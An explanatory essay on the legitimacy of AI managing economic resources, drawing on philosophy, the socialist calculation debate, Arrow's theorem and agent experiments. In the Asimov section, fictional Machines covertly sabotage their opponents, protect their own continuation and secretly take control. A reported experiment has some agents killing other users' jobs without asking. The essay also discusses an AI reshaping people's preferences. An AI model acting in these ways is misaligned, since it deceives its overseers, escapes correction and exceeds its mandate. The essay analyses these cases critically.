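# Legitimacy and self-government when AI manages economic resources

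## What is being proposed, and what is in dispute?

Resource allocation means deciding who gets money, goods, services or investment, and on what conditions. Markets do much of it through prices, and elected bodies do much of the rest through taxes, budgets and benefit rules. Since the mid-twentieth century, writers have imagined handing the job to a machine that could do it better than either, at first in science fiction. The head of a leading AI company has since discussed the idea seriously, and a few governments have begun to give AI systems formal roles.

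Proposals for AI to manage economic resources range from software that helps a town treasurer with a spreadsheet to a planner for the whole planet. Most of the difficulties with a planetary planner already arise in a city budget, which is easier to picture.

### A city of one million

Austin, Texas, for example, had 993,588 residents in 2024, according to The Daily Texan's *Austin voters reject tax rate increase, city releases new budget proposal* (2025). The City of Austin's *Austin City Council Approves Amended Fiscal Year 2025-2026 Budget* (2025) puts yearly spending at $6.3 billion, or roughly $6,300 per resident. Nearly $1.5 billion of that is the general fund, which covers public safety, public health, homelessness and housing programs, parks, libraries, animal services and the arts, according to Community Impact's *City Council approves Austin's trimmed budget, lower tax rate* (2025).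 Money spent on an ambulance crew can't be spent on libraries. What a crew costs and how many minutes it saves are technical questions, but how many library hours a saved minute is worth is a judgment that ambulance data can't settle.

In 2025 Austin's voters overruled one of these decisions. The council had planned on a higher property tax rate, and the mayor supported it. On November 4 a little over 63% of voters rejected it, which removed about $100 million from the general fund. The city published a smaller budget three days later, and the council passed an amended version on November 20.

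An imaginary city of the same size has the same $100 million budget shortfall and an AI that can work out how to close it. How far the AI governs the city depends on which decisions the city has handed over to it.

- Advice: the AI recommends. It proposes, say, closing four library branches and sparing the mental health crisis teams, and it shows its estimates. The council can adopt the plan, amend it or throw it out.
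- Bounded delegation: the AI decides within goals people set. The council has laid down in advance that ambulances must not get slower, that the tax rate stays where it is and that no district may lose more than a fixed share of its services. Inside those limits the AI picks the cuts, and they take effect without a vote.
- Full delegation: the AI also sets the goals. It settles whether ambulances should outrank libraries at all, and whether the city should tax more instead of cutting, and it may settle both differently next year.

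The categories in this list can overlap. People could set the goal "Keep the city safe and pleasant", but it is so vague that an AI acting on it would in effect be choosing the goals itself. Similarly, if a council sees only three options picked by an AI and has only a week to read them, the council still votes, but the AI's advice has already settled much of the decision.

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher uses the broader term "algocracy" for a system of rule in which algorithms structure and limit human participation in decisions. He means the term neutrally, and it includes systems that people still supervise. He also borrows a distinction from the debate over military drones. A human is "in the loop" if the machine acts only on a human command, "on the loop" if it acts by itself while someone watches and can override it, and "out of the loop" if nobody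 can override it. This scale measures whether a person can stop a decision, not who chose the goal, so a city could run bounded delegation with an official watching every transfer or with nobody looking until the end of the year. Danaher adds that, at every level, the humans in the loop may be unable to second-guess an algorithm that relies on factors too complex for people to understand.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that designers can choose an AI agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They define five levels by the user's role, from operator through approver to observer. A city could therefore limit an AI to giving advice even if the AI could write the whole budget alone. But the scheme assumes a single user, and a city can have a million, so somebody has to decide whether the approver is the mayor, the council or the voters.

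### Four questions that people run together

If the imaginary city tries bounded delegation for five years and a resident asks whether it is working, she could mean at least four things.

She could be asking whether the outcomes are good, for example whether ambulances arrive sooner, fewer people sleep outside, and the tax bill is bearable. People can answer much of this by measuring, once they agree on what to measure.

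Someone who objects to AI management may be asking whether the AI has any right to decide. This is a question of legitimacy, which is the right to make binding decisions for others, as distinct from making good ones. Philosophers disagree about how distinct the two are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) contrasts two well-known positions. For Philip Pettit, a state that imposes its order in the wrong way is illegitimate, however just that order may be. For John Rawls, just institutions are always legitimate, though unjust ones can be legitimate too. So a Rawlsian who calls the AI's rule illegitimate must find some injustice in it, while a follower of Pettit can object to how that rule was imposed even if the AI's budget is just.

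On a more radical view, a procedure's legitimacy depends only on its results. If so, the question about rights reduces to the question about outcomes, and whoever budgets best should do the budgeting. This arrangement is called epistocracy, or rule by whoever is most likely to decide correctly. Danaher doubts that anyone holds the view in its pure form, and favors a mixture in which both the results and the procedure count.

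Third, she might want to know whether her neighbors accept the arrangement. Perceived legitimacy is a fact about people's attitudes, which surveys and experiments can measure. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" in roughly this sense. For him, a regime has legitimacy when the people living under it believe in it, whether out of tradition, faith in a leader or trust in legality. Such belief makes a regime stable, but it does not show that the regime has the right to rule, since many people have believed in the divine right of kings.

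Finally, she may be asking whether the city could take the decision back. Austin could, because its voters could refuse the money through a ballot measure and its officials knew how to write another budget. Collective self-government means that a people makes, contests and revises the decisions that bind it, which takes both formal power and practical means. The practical means include civic capacity, which is the skills, habits, knowledge and institutions a people needs to govern itself, and leverage, which is the power people hold over a ruler because the ruler needs their work, taxes, votes or cooperation. After thirty years of AI budgets, the imaginary city might still have every legal power it started with but employ nobody who could draft a budget without AI.

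Political philosophers say that a person or group is dominated when another has unchecked power to interfere with them, whether or not the other uses it. A city that cannot take back control of its budget from an AI is dominated even when every resident likes the budget. Answering yes to one of the four questions therefore doesn't settle the others. For example, residents could be happy with good budgets from an AI that nobody authorized and nobody can remove.

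### Why suppose that the AI is benevolent?

People can reject a corrupt or malfunctioning ruler without a theory of self-government. The harder case is an AI that allocates resources competently and aims at the good of the people affected. If something is still wrong with its rule, the problem must be that it rules at all, not how it rules. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a paper on AI and law, allows for this objection, suggesting that people might not want AI to fully replace human participation in decisions even if the AIs were "robustly aligned" to their users' interests. The same passage supports using AI to help residents follow local government proceedings they have no time to attend, so the concern is with replacing human participation rather than with any use of AI in local government.

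Even if an AI is benevolent, people will still disagree about how it should allocate resources. A night-shift nurse and a retired librarian, for example, want different budgets, and goodwill toward both does not determine how much weight to give each.

The assumption also sets aside what may be the best practical reason for keeping people in charge, which is that they could be wrong about the manager. So someone who finds all the remaining objections weak does not yet have a reason to hand a budget to any existing system. Methods for aligning present models, which means getting them to pursue the aims that people intend, are imperfect. Developers cannot yet be sure that a model that behaves well in tests will behave the same way once it holds real power.

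### Asimov's Machines

In his short story "The Evitable Conflict", published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in June 1950, Isaac Asimov imagined a benevolent form of economic management by AI. In 2052, four vast computers called the Machines direct the economies of the Earth's four regions, and the First Law of Robotics forbids them to harm human beings. Stephen Byerley, the elected World Co-ordinator, says that unemployment, shortages and famine have ended. Ownership of factories no longer matters, because whoever owns them runs them as the Machines direct. Nobody forces people to comply, but they do so, in Byerley's words, "because it was the wisest course and men knew it".

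Then World Steel overproduces by twenty thousand tons, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind, and a mercury mine in Spain misses its targets. Byerley suspects the Society for Humanity, a movement of powerful people who oppose the Machines, of disobeying instructions in order to discredit them, and he plans to outlaw it. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that the Machines are arranging these minor failures themselves, to move their opponents out of influential jobs. On her account, they have extended the First Law from individuals to humanity as a whole, and they protect themselves because humanity would suffer without them. An engineer loses his post and a plant owner ends up as an employee in a rival's plant, but nobody is badly hurt.

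Executives cannot escape the Machine's control by disobeying it. If an executive tends to stray from instructions, the Machine uses that tendency as data and adjusts its next instruction so that the executive's deviation produces the intended result. When Byerley's staff ask a Machine to explain the steel error, it replies that the matter "admits of no explanation". Calvin concedes that her theory is a guess.

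The Machines formally only give advice, and Byerley himself points out that they have no means of enforcing it. If Calvin is right, this has become full delegation, since the Machines may now be steering society toward a pastoral, wholly urban or caste-based form, whichever they judge best, without telling anyone. No one in the story voted for that change or noticed when it happened. The results are still excellent. Yearly waste in the Eastern Region is under a tenth of one percent of output, and most people are content. The official in charge of the Tropic Region insists of the Machine that "we could do without it, if we had to", but Calvin's theory implies that this confidence is misplaced.

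Byerley protests that mankind "has lost its own say in its future". Calvin answers that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of climate, war and economic forces it did not understand. A story is not evidence of how real systems would behave, but her argument is serious because it compares rule by Machines with the world as it has been, not with an ideal of self-rule. However, she overlooks that the Machines' control of the economy is a ruler's power over people, which droughts and slumps are not, even though they interfere with people's lives. This difference does not settle whether people should accept a famine to escape that kind of power.

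### Amodei's passage

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, describes what powerful AI could do for the world if all goes well. Near the end, Amodei asks how people will live once AI does almost everything better and more cheaply than they can. One possibility he raises is a capitalist economy of AI systems, which "give out resources" to humans according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". That judgment would be "ultimately derived from human values".

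How much is delegated depends on what "ultimately derived" means. If people write the values down and can revise them, the arrangement is bounded delegation on an enormous scale. It is full delegation if the AI systems work out the values themselves and apply them as they see fit.

The passage is speculation, not a plan. Amodei lists the idea alongside a large universal basic income and the possibility that human work keeps its value, and says each has "tons of possible problems". Earlier in the essay, he opposes giving an AI full control of economic policy. He doubts that an AI could solve the "socialist calculation problem", the difficulty of centrally planning an economy, and writes, "I don't think governments will (or should) turn over their economic policy" to an AI even if it could.

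Shortly afterwards, however, he finds it plausible that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" could match or exceed the growth of about 10% a year that several East Asian economies achieved in the late twentieth century. He asks how governments in poorer countries might come to adopt such AIs while respecting self-determination. The two positions are compatible if the AI only pulls a few large levers, as he says the East Asian planners did, and leaves the rest of the economy alone. But a finance minister's decisions affect the whole country, and he does not say in this passage who would set the minister's goals.

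By January 2026, Amodei's doubts had shifted to whether humanity's social, political and technological systems are mature enough to wield the power that AI is about to give them, which he calls "deeply unclear" in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

### Desirability, legitimacy and erosion

One of the three disputes this raises is whether AI management is desirable. Supporters point to the benefits better allocation could bring; in Asimov's fictional 2052, people have food. Some critics doubt that an AI would outperform markets and elected bodies. Others grant that it would, but hold that well-supplied people would still lack something if they had no part in the decisions. This second group disagrees with supporters about whether governing has any value apart from its results.

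Even if everyone agreed that delegation was desirable, its legitimacy would still be in dispute. Suppose 90% of the imaginary city's voters choose full delegation. Their vote may not bind the other 10%, or the children who will grow up under the AI's budgets without having voted on anything. It is also unclear whether a people can use its right to govern itself to give that right up.

The dispute over erosion is more factual than the other two. The claim is that years of good AI management would weaken a people's civic capacity and leverage until they could no longer take back control of their decisions, even if they wanted to. If that is true, it changes the other two disputes, because a city that thought it was voting on a five-year trial would in practice be voting on something much closer to a permanent transfer of control.

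## Could an AI allocate resources better than markets and elected bodies?

The case for letting an AI control a budget depends on the claim that it would allocate money better than current arrangements do. Economists spent much of the twentieth century arguing about a similar claim for socialist planning boards, in what historians call the socialist calculation debate. Advances in computing have since overcome most of the objections about arithmetic, but the objections about where economic knowledge comes from are harder to dismiss.

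### A railroad without prices

The debate began with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), by the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises. Mises imagined a state that owns every mine, factory and machine but lets people trade the consumer goods it hands out. If smokers trade cigars for cigarettes, planners can see the exchange rate. But blast furnaces have no price, because the state owns all of them and nobody trades them.

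The problem arises when the state considers building a new railroad. Its planners know how much iron and labor the line will take and how much coal it will save. To find out whether the savings exceed the costs, they have to express all three in one unit, and Mises thought only money prices made that possible. The state can still build the line by decree, but it can't tell whether it has wasted resources. Mises allowed an exception for an economy in which nothing ever changes, because it could keep copying the last arrangement it inherited from a market.

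Mises's argument is weaker against a city than against a planetary planner. He pointed out that municipal enterprises can keep proper accounts because they operate inside a market economy and use its prices. An AI running Austin's budget could likewise look up the price of an ambulance. Asimov's Machines direct every factory on Earth, so they would have no outside market to take prices from.

Prices also don't have to come from trade. In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich, who was helping a plywood maker schedule its machines, worked out an early form of linear programming, a method for finding the best plan within fixed limits. The solution gives each scarce input a "shadow price", which is how much the plan's results would improve with one more unit of that input. If ten more tons of steel would let the plan deliver one more tractor, a ton of steel is worth a tenth of a tractor.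 A planner with complete data could therefore calculate what inputs are worth without a market, but it would still need a way to get the data.

### Half-empty ships

The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic if someone had all the relevant information, but nobody ever does. He was thinking less of scientific knowledge than of what he called the circumstances of time and place. A shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which flat will come free next week. Such facts are valuable but soon go out of date. Official statistics lose them because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be what matters for the decision.

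Hayek's solution was to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", who could learn what he needs to know about everybody else from prices. Suppose a source of tin disappears. The price rises, and thousands of firms use less tin or switch to substitutes, though hardly any of them know what happened. They only need to know that tin has become scarcer relative to the other things they could use.

Hayek's argument against central planning also counts against elected bodies. A city council that sets library hours is a central planner on a small scale, working from statistics and whatever people tell it at hearings. An AI that took over the council's budget would replace one planner with another, so it would only have to know more than the council did. To replace the markets around the city, it would have to gather and use the knowledge scattered among buyers and sellers, which Hayek thought no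 central planner could do.

### Lange's computer and Chile's telex machines

In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed that a planning board imitate the market by posting prices, watching for shortages and gluts, and adjusting. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, he argued that an electronic computer could skip the slow trial and error and solve the equations directly. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* quotes his description of the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". The Soviet computer scientist Victor Glushkov also saw promise in computers, and in 1962 he proposed a nationwide network for the planned economy to his government. The proposal worried US officials enough that the CIA set up a task force, but the Soviet government never built the full network.

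Chile came closer to trying something like this, on a much smaller scale. In 1971 Salvador Allende's socialist government, which was nationalizing companies faster than it could learn to run them, hired the British management theorist Stafford Beer to design Project Cybersyn. Telex machines in state enterprises sent production figures to Santiago, where software looked for unusual changes. To protect local autonomy, Beer gave factories some time to fix a problem before the system alerted the level above. His team also built a prototype control room. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used the telex network to direct the trucks they still had, and many of them credited it with keeping supplies moving. That success owed more to fast communication than to computer planning. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project before anyone could find out whether it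 improved allocation.

### What more computing solves

Lange was mostly right that computers could solve the equations needed to plan an economy. Companies now routinely solve very large planning problems, and an AI could solve far more of them.

More computing power also overcomes much of the problem Hayek saw with statistics. In 1945 a central office had to work with totals because nobody could read every receipt. An AI can read them all, along with the position and load of every ship. It can also pick up some tacit knowledge, the know-how people use but can't put into words, by finding patterns in what skilled workers do.

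Some economic knowledge, however, may not exist until people choose. A night-shift nurse has no settled view of what a bakery that opens at five in the morning is worth to her until she walks past one and sees the price. The Daily Economy's *The Knowledge Socialists (Still) Can't Calculate* describes economic knowledge as "defined in the process of its emergence", a phrase it borrows from the economist James Buchanan. If that is right, the planner cannot collect such knowledge beforehand, however good its sensors are.

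An AI could perhaps predict what people would choose, but its predictions would rest on records of people choosing with their own money among real alternatives, and those records would become outdated if the AI took the choices away. It could keep them current by offering goods at various prices and watching what sells, but then it would be running a market. Even an excellent planner would therefore have to leave people plenty of real choices as consumers and workers, though this objection doesn't rule out an AI that owns the factories or decides what to build.

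People also have incentives to misreport, and computing can only reduce this problem. If the city's AI asks each department what it needs, each has a reason to exaggerate. Soviet factory managers had a reason to hide what they could produce, because a good year brought a higher target. An AI would catch many lies by checking reports against other data, but a fire chief can still judge how much harder the crews could work better than any sensor can measure it. A benevolent manager can make the problem worse, because giving the most to whoever is struggling gives people a reason to look as if they are struggling. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, lists truthful reporting among the problems that AI planning leaves open, along with the gaming of metrics, where people improve a number without improving the thing it measures. In a market, a firm that overstates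 its need for steel has to pay for the steel, though people lie in markets too, as when the seller of a used car hides its defects.

The remaining objection, from Zou, is that entrepreneurs discover what people want by betting that a product will sell, and that prediction cannot replace this. The objection works better as an argument against a single planner than as a claim that machines lack ideas, since an advanced AI might have more ideas than all entrepreneurs combined. When ten firms compete, one can try an idea that the other nine think is foolish. A single planner tries only the ideas it believes in, unless it sets money aside for projects it expects to fail.

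Some people who build AI agree with Hayek. In a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the economist Donald Boudreaux (DBx, 2026), the AI company Thinking Machines blames the failure of central planning on knowledge that is "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately", and says that centralized intelligence faces the same challenge. Boudreaux himself argues that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can. That goes too far, because AI can read receipts and learn from a skilled worker, which an abacus can't do.

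### A chain of cafés

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, make the most careful recent case that AI will favor central control. They model a firm with a headquarters and local managers, such as a café chain, to work out who should own the cafés. Each party decides how much effort to put in, and no contract can specify that effort in advance. The parties then split the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each one the average of what it adds on joining the group, taken over every order in which the group could have formed.

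Two numbers drive the result. The coordination multiplier λ is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs both cafés together. Local autonomy α, between 0 and 1, is the share of her effort's value that she could realize without headquarters. If headquarters owns everything, the part of her incentive that depends on ownership is λ/6. If she owns her café, it is 1/6 + α/2, because she could walk away and still earn something. Central ownership is therefore sure to produce more whenever

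λ > 1 + 3α.

With α at 0.2, coordination would have to make effort more than 60% more productive.

The model represents Hayek's argument as the restriction that a manager cannot transfer her local knowledge to anyone else. Under this restriction, a café is useless without its manager, so headquarters gains nothing from owning it and local ownership is always better. AI removes the restriction by turning her knowledge into data that headquarters can hold, so the inequality above applies again.

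AI also raises the number of cafés that headquarters can keep track of. With N cafés, of which headquarters can process K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For 100 cafés and the same α, λ has to exceed about 2.4 if headquarters can follow only 50 of them, and about 1.2 if it can follow all 100.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite retail as evidence that this is already happening. In the 1980s, the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a system at headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to its head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The market share of the four largest American retailers has risen from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. These examples fit the theory, but they show only that firms can grow larger inside a market economy. Walmart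 decides what to stock using prices that it doesn't set alone, much as Mises said municipal enterprises did.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply written for the same conference volume, the economist Avi Goldfarb notes that knowledge can also flow outward from the center. A café franchise keeps much of its marketing and supply-chain skill at headquarters, and a restaurant owner with a good AI might no longer need the franchise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig admit this possibility but expect centralization to prevail where local decisions depend heavily on one another. Goldfarb also has "quibbles" with the leap from a model of the firm to conclusions about Hayek and socialism, and adds that, by the same reasoning, decentralizing AI would bring about an age of democratic capitalism.

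His complaint seems right. The model shows how AI could weaken Hayek's reason for leaving decisions with the person on the spot. It covers parties who already sell into a market, and "more efficient" here means a larger total surplus, regardless of who receives it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list limits: rare situations with little data, people's more idiosyncratic tastes, and the speed of light, which makes a rover on Mars wait minutes for an answer from Earth. They expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy.

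### If markets improve too

A planner using AI would compete with markets whose participants also use AI. In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that the standard case for markets and democracy still holds with advanced AI and in places becomes stronger. They accept that AI will be good at aggregating information but doubt that it can replace markets in eliciting it, for the reasons the nurse and bakery examples illustrate.

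They then suppose that a superintelligent planner has solved every information problem and wants only to maximize welfare. Even this planner, they say, could not beat the market in principle. They rely on two theorems of welfare economics. The first is that, under certain conditions, a competitive market reaches a Pareto-efficient outcome, in which nobody could gain without someone else losing. The second is that society can reach any such outcome through the market if it first redistributes wealth in the right way. At best, the planner would reach the same outcome at lower cost, but AI would also be lowering the cost of market transactions.

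However, the theorems hold only under demanding conditions, including competition and the absence of external effects such as pollution. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge this and argue that AI will shrink many market failures, for example by making it cheaper to verify quality or to measure what pollution costs. But cities fund much of what they provide because markets supply too little of it. The right redistribution is also hard to find. The textbook version uses lump-sum transfers, which depend on fixed traits such as earning ability rather than on what a person chooses to earn, and people have good reason to conceal those traits. An AI that knew more about them could make combining markets with transfers work better than it does today, which suggests that AI managers may complement markets as often as they compete with them.

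Goldstein and Salib rely on elected government to provide what markets supply badly. One of their arguments is that a ruler who needs only a few supporters can buy them off with private favors, while a ruler who needs half the electorate does better by providing roads and schools that everybody can use. This explains why democracies outperform selfish autocrats, but it doesn't apply to an AI manager that would provide roads and schools anyway. They also concede that the accuracy of majority votes will matter less as technology improves everyone's predictions.

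The error-correction argument for elections holds up better. Voters can vote out whoever is in charge when they notice things going badly, even if they don't know the best policy. A competent AI makes fewer mistakes, but it would still need to be told about the ones it makes, and an election is a signal that officials cannot easily ignore. This supports bounded delegation at least as well as the present system, because a city can let an AI choose the cuts and still vote every few years on the limits it works within.

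### One agent for everybody

Experiments with AI agents have begun to compare one allocator with many. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent managing a scarce shared resource for all users (the coordinator) with a team in which each user had a separate agent. Agents could exchange messages in only some of the teams. The study covered 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models, and usually ran each scenario 20 times under each arrangement.

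In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers had jobs to run overnight, but the computing budget was too small to run every job. In another, four programmers wanted their fixes merged before a software release, but the test machines couldn't check every fix in time. In a third, a clinic was fully booked, so fitting in an urgent patient meant moving a routine one. The table gives the results for two of Anthropic's models, with teams that could communicate. The clinic results are from the harder condition, in which facts about a patient arrived over several calls.

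| Setting and score | Model | Separate agents | One agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of best possible value | Claude Opus 5 | 30% | 64% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 32% |
| Software release: share of best possible value | Claude Opus 5 | 81% | 92% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time, displaced patient rebooked | Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 85% |
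| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 45% | 60% |

In the fourth setting, one user had made a specific request within a group order or booking, such as a shared food cart with a spending cap. The coordinator honored the request about twice as often as the teams did. Teams sharing the computing budget did even worse when they could not communicate, reaching 7% and 2% of the best possible value.

Much of the failure looks like passivity. When teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents, by contrast, killed or shrank other users' jobs without asking, and did so between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. At the clinic, Opus 5's agents often had all the facts and still booked the urgent patient for a later day.

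These numbers support using a single allocator, but they are weak evidence against markets, because the teams had no market. No agent could pay another to wait, and nobody owned a share of the budget to sell. The coordinator also received every user's request directly, so in most scenarios it didn't face Hayek's problem of using knowledge dispersed among many people. The researchers had also fixed what each job was worth, so there was a right answer, although the agents had to infer it from what users told them.

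Better rules also improved the results of many teams. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent and told it to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users beat the coordinator. At the clinic, three plain instructions, including one to book the patient before ending the call, raised Opus 5's teams from 70.5% to 95.3% across all scenarios, compared with 84.3% for its coordinator. Many separate agents with good rules could therefore outperform one agent without them. Human economies get such rules from property law, contracts and prices.

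The teams in *Worse Together* may also have done badly because all the agents on a team ran the same model. Other experiments suggest that copies coordinate badly. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), AI agents that received the same traffic warning kept avoiding the emptier road. Of 240 human participants, 129 got their average trip under 60 minutes, and no agent did. The researchers attribute this to the shared model, which gave many drivers the same decision rule. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a related failure, in which groups of nine agents left usable capacity idle. Giving each agent a different random number reduced the loss. Real markets already have that kind of variety because the people in them differ.

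### One hundred units and two people

Even an AI that carried out plans better than any market or council would still need to know what the plans were for. Suppose it has 100 units of something to divide between A, who gains 3 from each unit, and B, who gains 1. It knows both figures exactly and aims to benefit both people.

If A gets x units, A gains 3x and B gains 100 − x. The total is 100 + 2x, which rises with x, so a manager that maximizes the total gives A everything. A manager that maximizes the gain of whoever is worse off equalizes the two gains, so 3x = 100 − x and x = 25. A manager that maximizes the product of the gains, a rule that the mathematician John Nash derived for bargaining, chooses x = 50, where 3x(100 − x) is highest.

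| What the manager maximizes | Units for A | Units for B | A's gain | B's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of gains | 100 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Gain of the worst-off | 25 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| Product of gains | 50 | 50 | 150 | 50 | 200 |

All three managers are benevolent and competent, yet one would give B nothing, another half and the third three quarters. We can't choose among them by collecting more data about A and B. Knowing why A gains more might help, since maximizing the total gain seems humane if A is hungry and B has just eaten, but less so if A simply has more expensive equipment to run. But deciding that hunger matters more than equipment is also a value judgment. Training the AI on people's reactions, as builders of reinforcement-learning allocators do, still requires someone to judge which reactions count, and who has the right to make that judgment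 is a question of legitimacy.

The rule also determines which lies are rewarded. Under the sum rule, B can get all 100 units by claiming to gain 4 from each. Under the worst-off rule, A can get more by appearing needier. If A claims to gain only 1 per unit, A's share rises from 25 units to 50. Neither lie works under the product rule, because the multipliers drop out of the calculation, but for the same reason the rule doesn't account for how much more A really benefits.

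### What Arrow's theorem rules out

An AI that combined everyone's preferences would still need a rule for combining them, and in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a limit on such rules. Suppose a finite number of people, at least two, rank three or more options, and the rule must turn any combination of their rankings into one consistent ranking for society. Arrow also required that if everyone prefers one option to another, society does too, and that society's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two. The only rules that meet all these conditions are dictatorships, in which society always follows one particular person's strict preferences.

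Majority voting can fail to produce a clear winner. Suppose three residents rank three options from best to worst. The first ranks them libraries, ambulances, tax cuts; the second ranks them ambulances, tax cuts, libraries; and the third ranks them tax cuts, libraries, ambulances. Libraries then beat ambulances by two votes to one, ambulances beat tax cuts, and tax cuts beat libraries. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore decide the outcome, and an AI that drafts the council's agenda would have that power.

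Arrow's theorem is a logical result, so an AI can't escape it by being more intelligent. If it combined everyone's rankings, it would face the same restrictions as a council or any other vote counter. People often read too much into the theorem, which doesn't show that democracy is impossible, that voters have no common interests, or that a dictator should rule. The "dictator" in the theorem is one of the people whose preferences are combined, rather than the AI or council combining them.

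The theorem also applies only to methods that use rankings alone. An AI that could measure how much each person gains, and compare gains between people, could apply the sum or worst-off rule, since both use such comparisons. Better measurement could therefore take the city outside the conditions of Arrow's proof, but the city would still face the earlier choice between A and B, with its figures of 100, 50 and 25.

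### Preferences that move

People's preferences change while the AI manages resources, though the discussion so far has treated them as fixed. If the city's AI closes a library branch, people nearby complain, find other things to do and after some years stop missing it. The philosopher Jon Elster called this kind of adjustment "sour grapes," after the fable in which a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. A survey ten years later might find residents content, and the AI would record the closure as a success.

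A manager that aims to satisfy people can therefore either give them what they want or change what they want. Under the rule that favors the worst-off, A and B each gained 75. If the AI can teach B to gain 3 from every unit, as A does, an even split gives each of them 150, twice as much from the same resources. The arithmetic is the same whether B received a good education or learned to be pleased with little.

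Advertisers, politicians and parents also shape preferences, so a ban on all such influence would disqualify every decision-maker. An AI manager would differ because it would be a single system that reaches everybody and can forecast how each policy will change them. Requiring it to respect people's current preferences would keep the city's tastes fixed and count against schools that change what children care about. If it instead had to respect their future preferences, it could shape the preferences used to judge its work. Today's residents might reject a plan that the people it produced would later praise, and the AI would need a reason beyond either group's opinion to favor one group over the other.

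## What happened when an AI divided money among real people?

Researchers at Google DeepMind have trained AIs to divide money and tested them by having them divide it among paid volunteers. The AI in a 2022 study was trained to win the volunteers' votes, and the one in a 2025 study was trained to leave them with as much money in total as possible. Unlike A and B, who only received their units, the volunteers could put less into the common fund if they disliked how the AI divided it.

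The AIs were small neural networks that could only divide money in one game. Training the 2025 system took less than a day on a single graphics processor. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people respond to an AI allocator than of how well a current AI could allocate money.

### A rule trained to win votes

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used an investment game with four players. In each round, every player receives some coins and decides how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a referee divides it among the players. One player, the "head", always starts the round with 10 coins. The other three all start with the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins depending on the group.

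Each coin a player puts into the fund becomes 1.6 coins, but if the referee splits the fund evenly, she gets back only 0.4 of a coin. She loses money by contributing even though the group gains, so real players contributed less and less over the rounds when the split was even.

Political philosophers have defended other ways of dividing such a fund. Suppose the head puts in 5 of 10 coins and each of the others puts in all 4 of their coins. The fund then grows from 17 coins to 27.2.

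| Rule | Basis for each player's share | Head receives | Each other player receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Everyone gets the same | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of one's own coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

The liberal egalitarian rule holds people responsible for what they do with their coins but not for how many they started with. Its weakness is that the head can lose coins by contributing, as in the table, where the head puts in 5 and gets 3.9 back. In the experiments, the poorer players quickly learned to contribute under this rule, but the head's contributions stayed flat, which left less to share.

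Training an AI on live players would have been slow and expensive, so Koster and colleagues first built virtual players, neural networks that imitated the choices people had made in pilot games. The virtual players also tended to vote for whichever referee had paid them more relative to their starting coins, because this had best predicted how real people voted. The AI then ran about five million simulated games and adjusted its rule to win more of these votes.

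The resulting rule is close to the liberal egalitarian one, but it returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of their coins. New groups of real people played ten rounds under this rule and ten under a rival, then voted on which to play again for more money. Each rule's chance of being used in the final rounds equaled its share of the group's four votes, so nobody could gain by voting strategically.

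| Rival to the AI's rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian, all groups | 54.5% |
| Liberal egalitarian, greatest inequality | 47.4% |
| AI trained on "rational" virtual players | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% |

Against the liberal egalitarian rule, the AI won 64.5% of the vote when everyone started with the same number of coins. Its lead disappeared when starting wealth was most unequal and the conflict between rich and poor was sharpest. There it won 47.4%, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie.

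The "rational" rival was trained the same way, except that its virtual players learned to maximize their own winnings instead of imitating people. When players started with unequal coins, it paid out mainly to the three poorer players, who outnumbered the richer "head" player. Real heads soon stopped contributing, and because the fund needed their coins, even the poorer players ended up worse off.

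Planners trained only on artificial people can go wrong in other ways. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of this field, describes a simulated tax planner, the AI Economist. It settled on marginal tax rates above 50% for every income level and as high as 80% for people with lower incomes, which few governments would consider.

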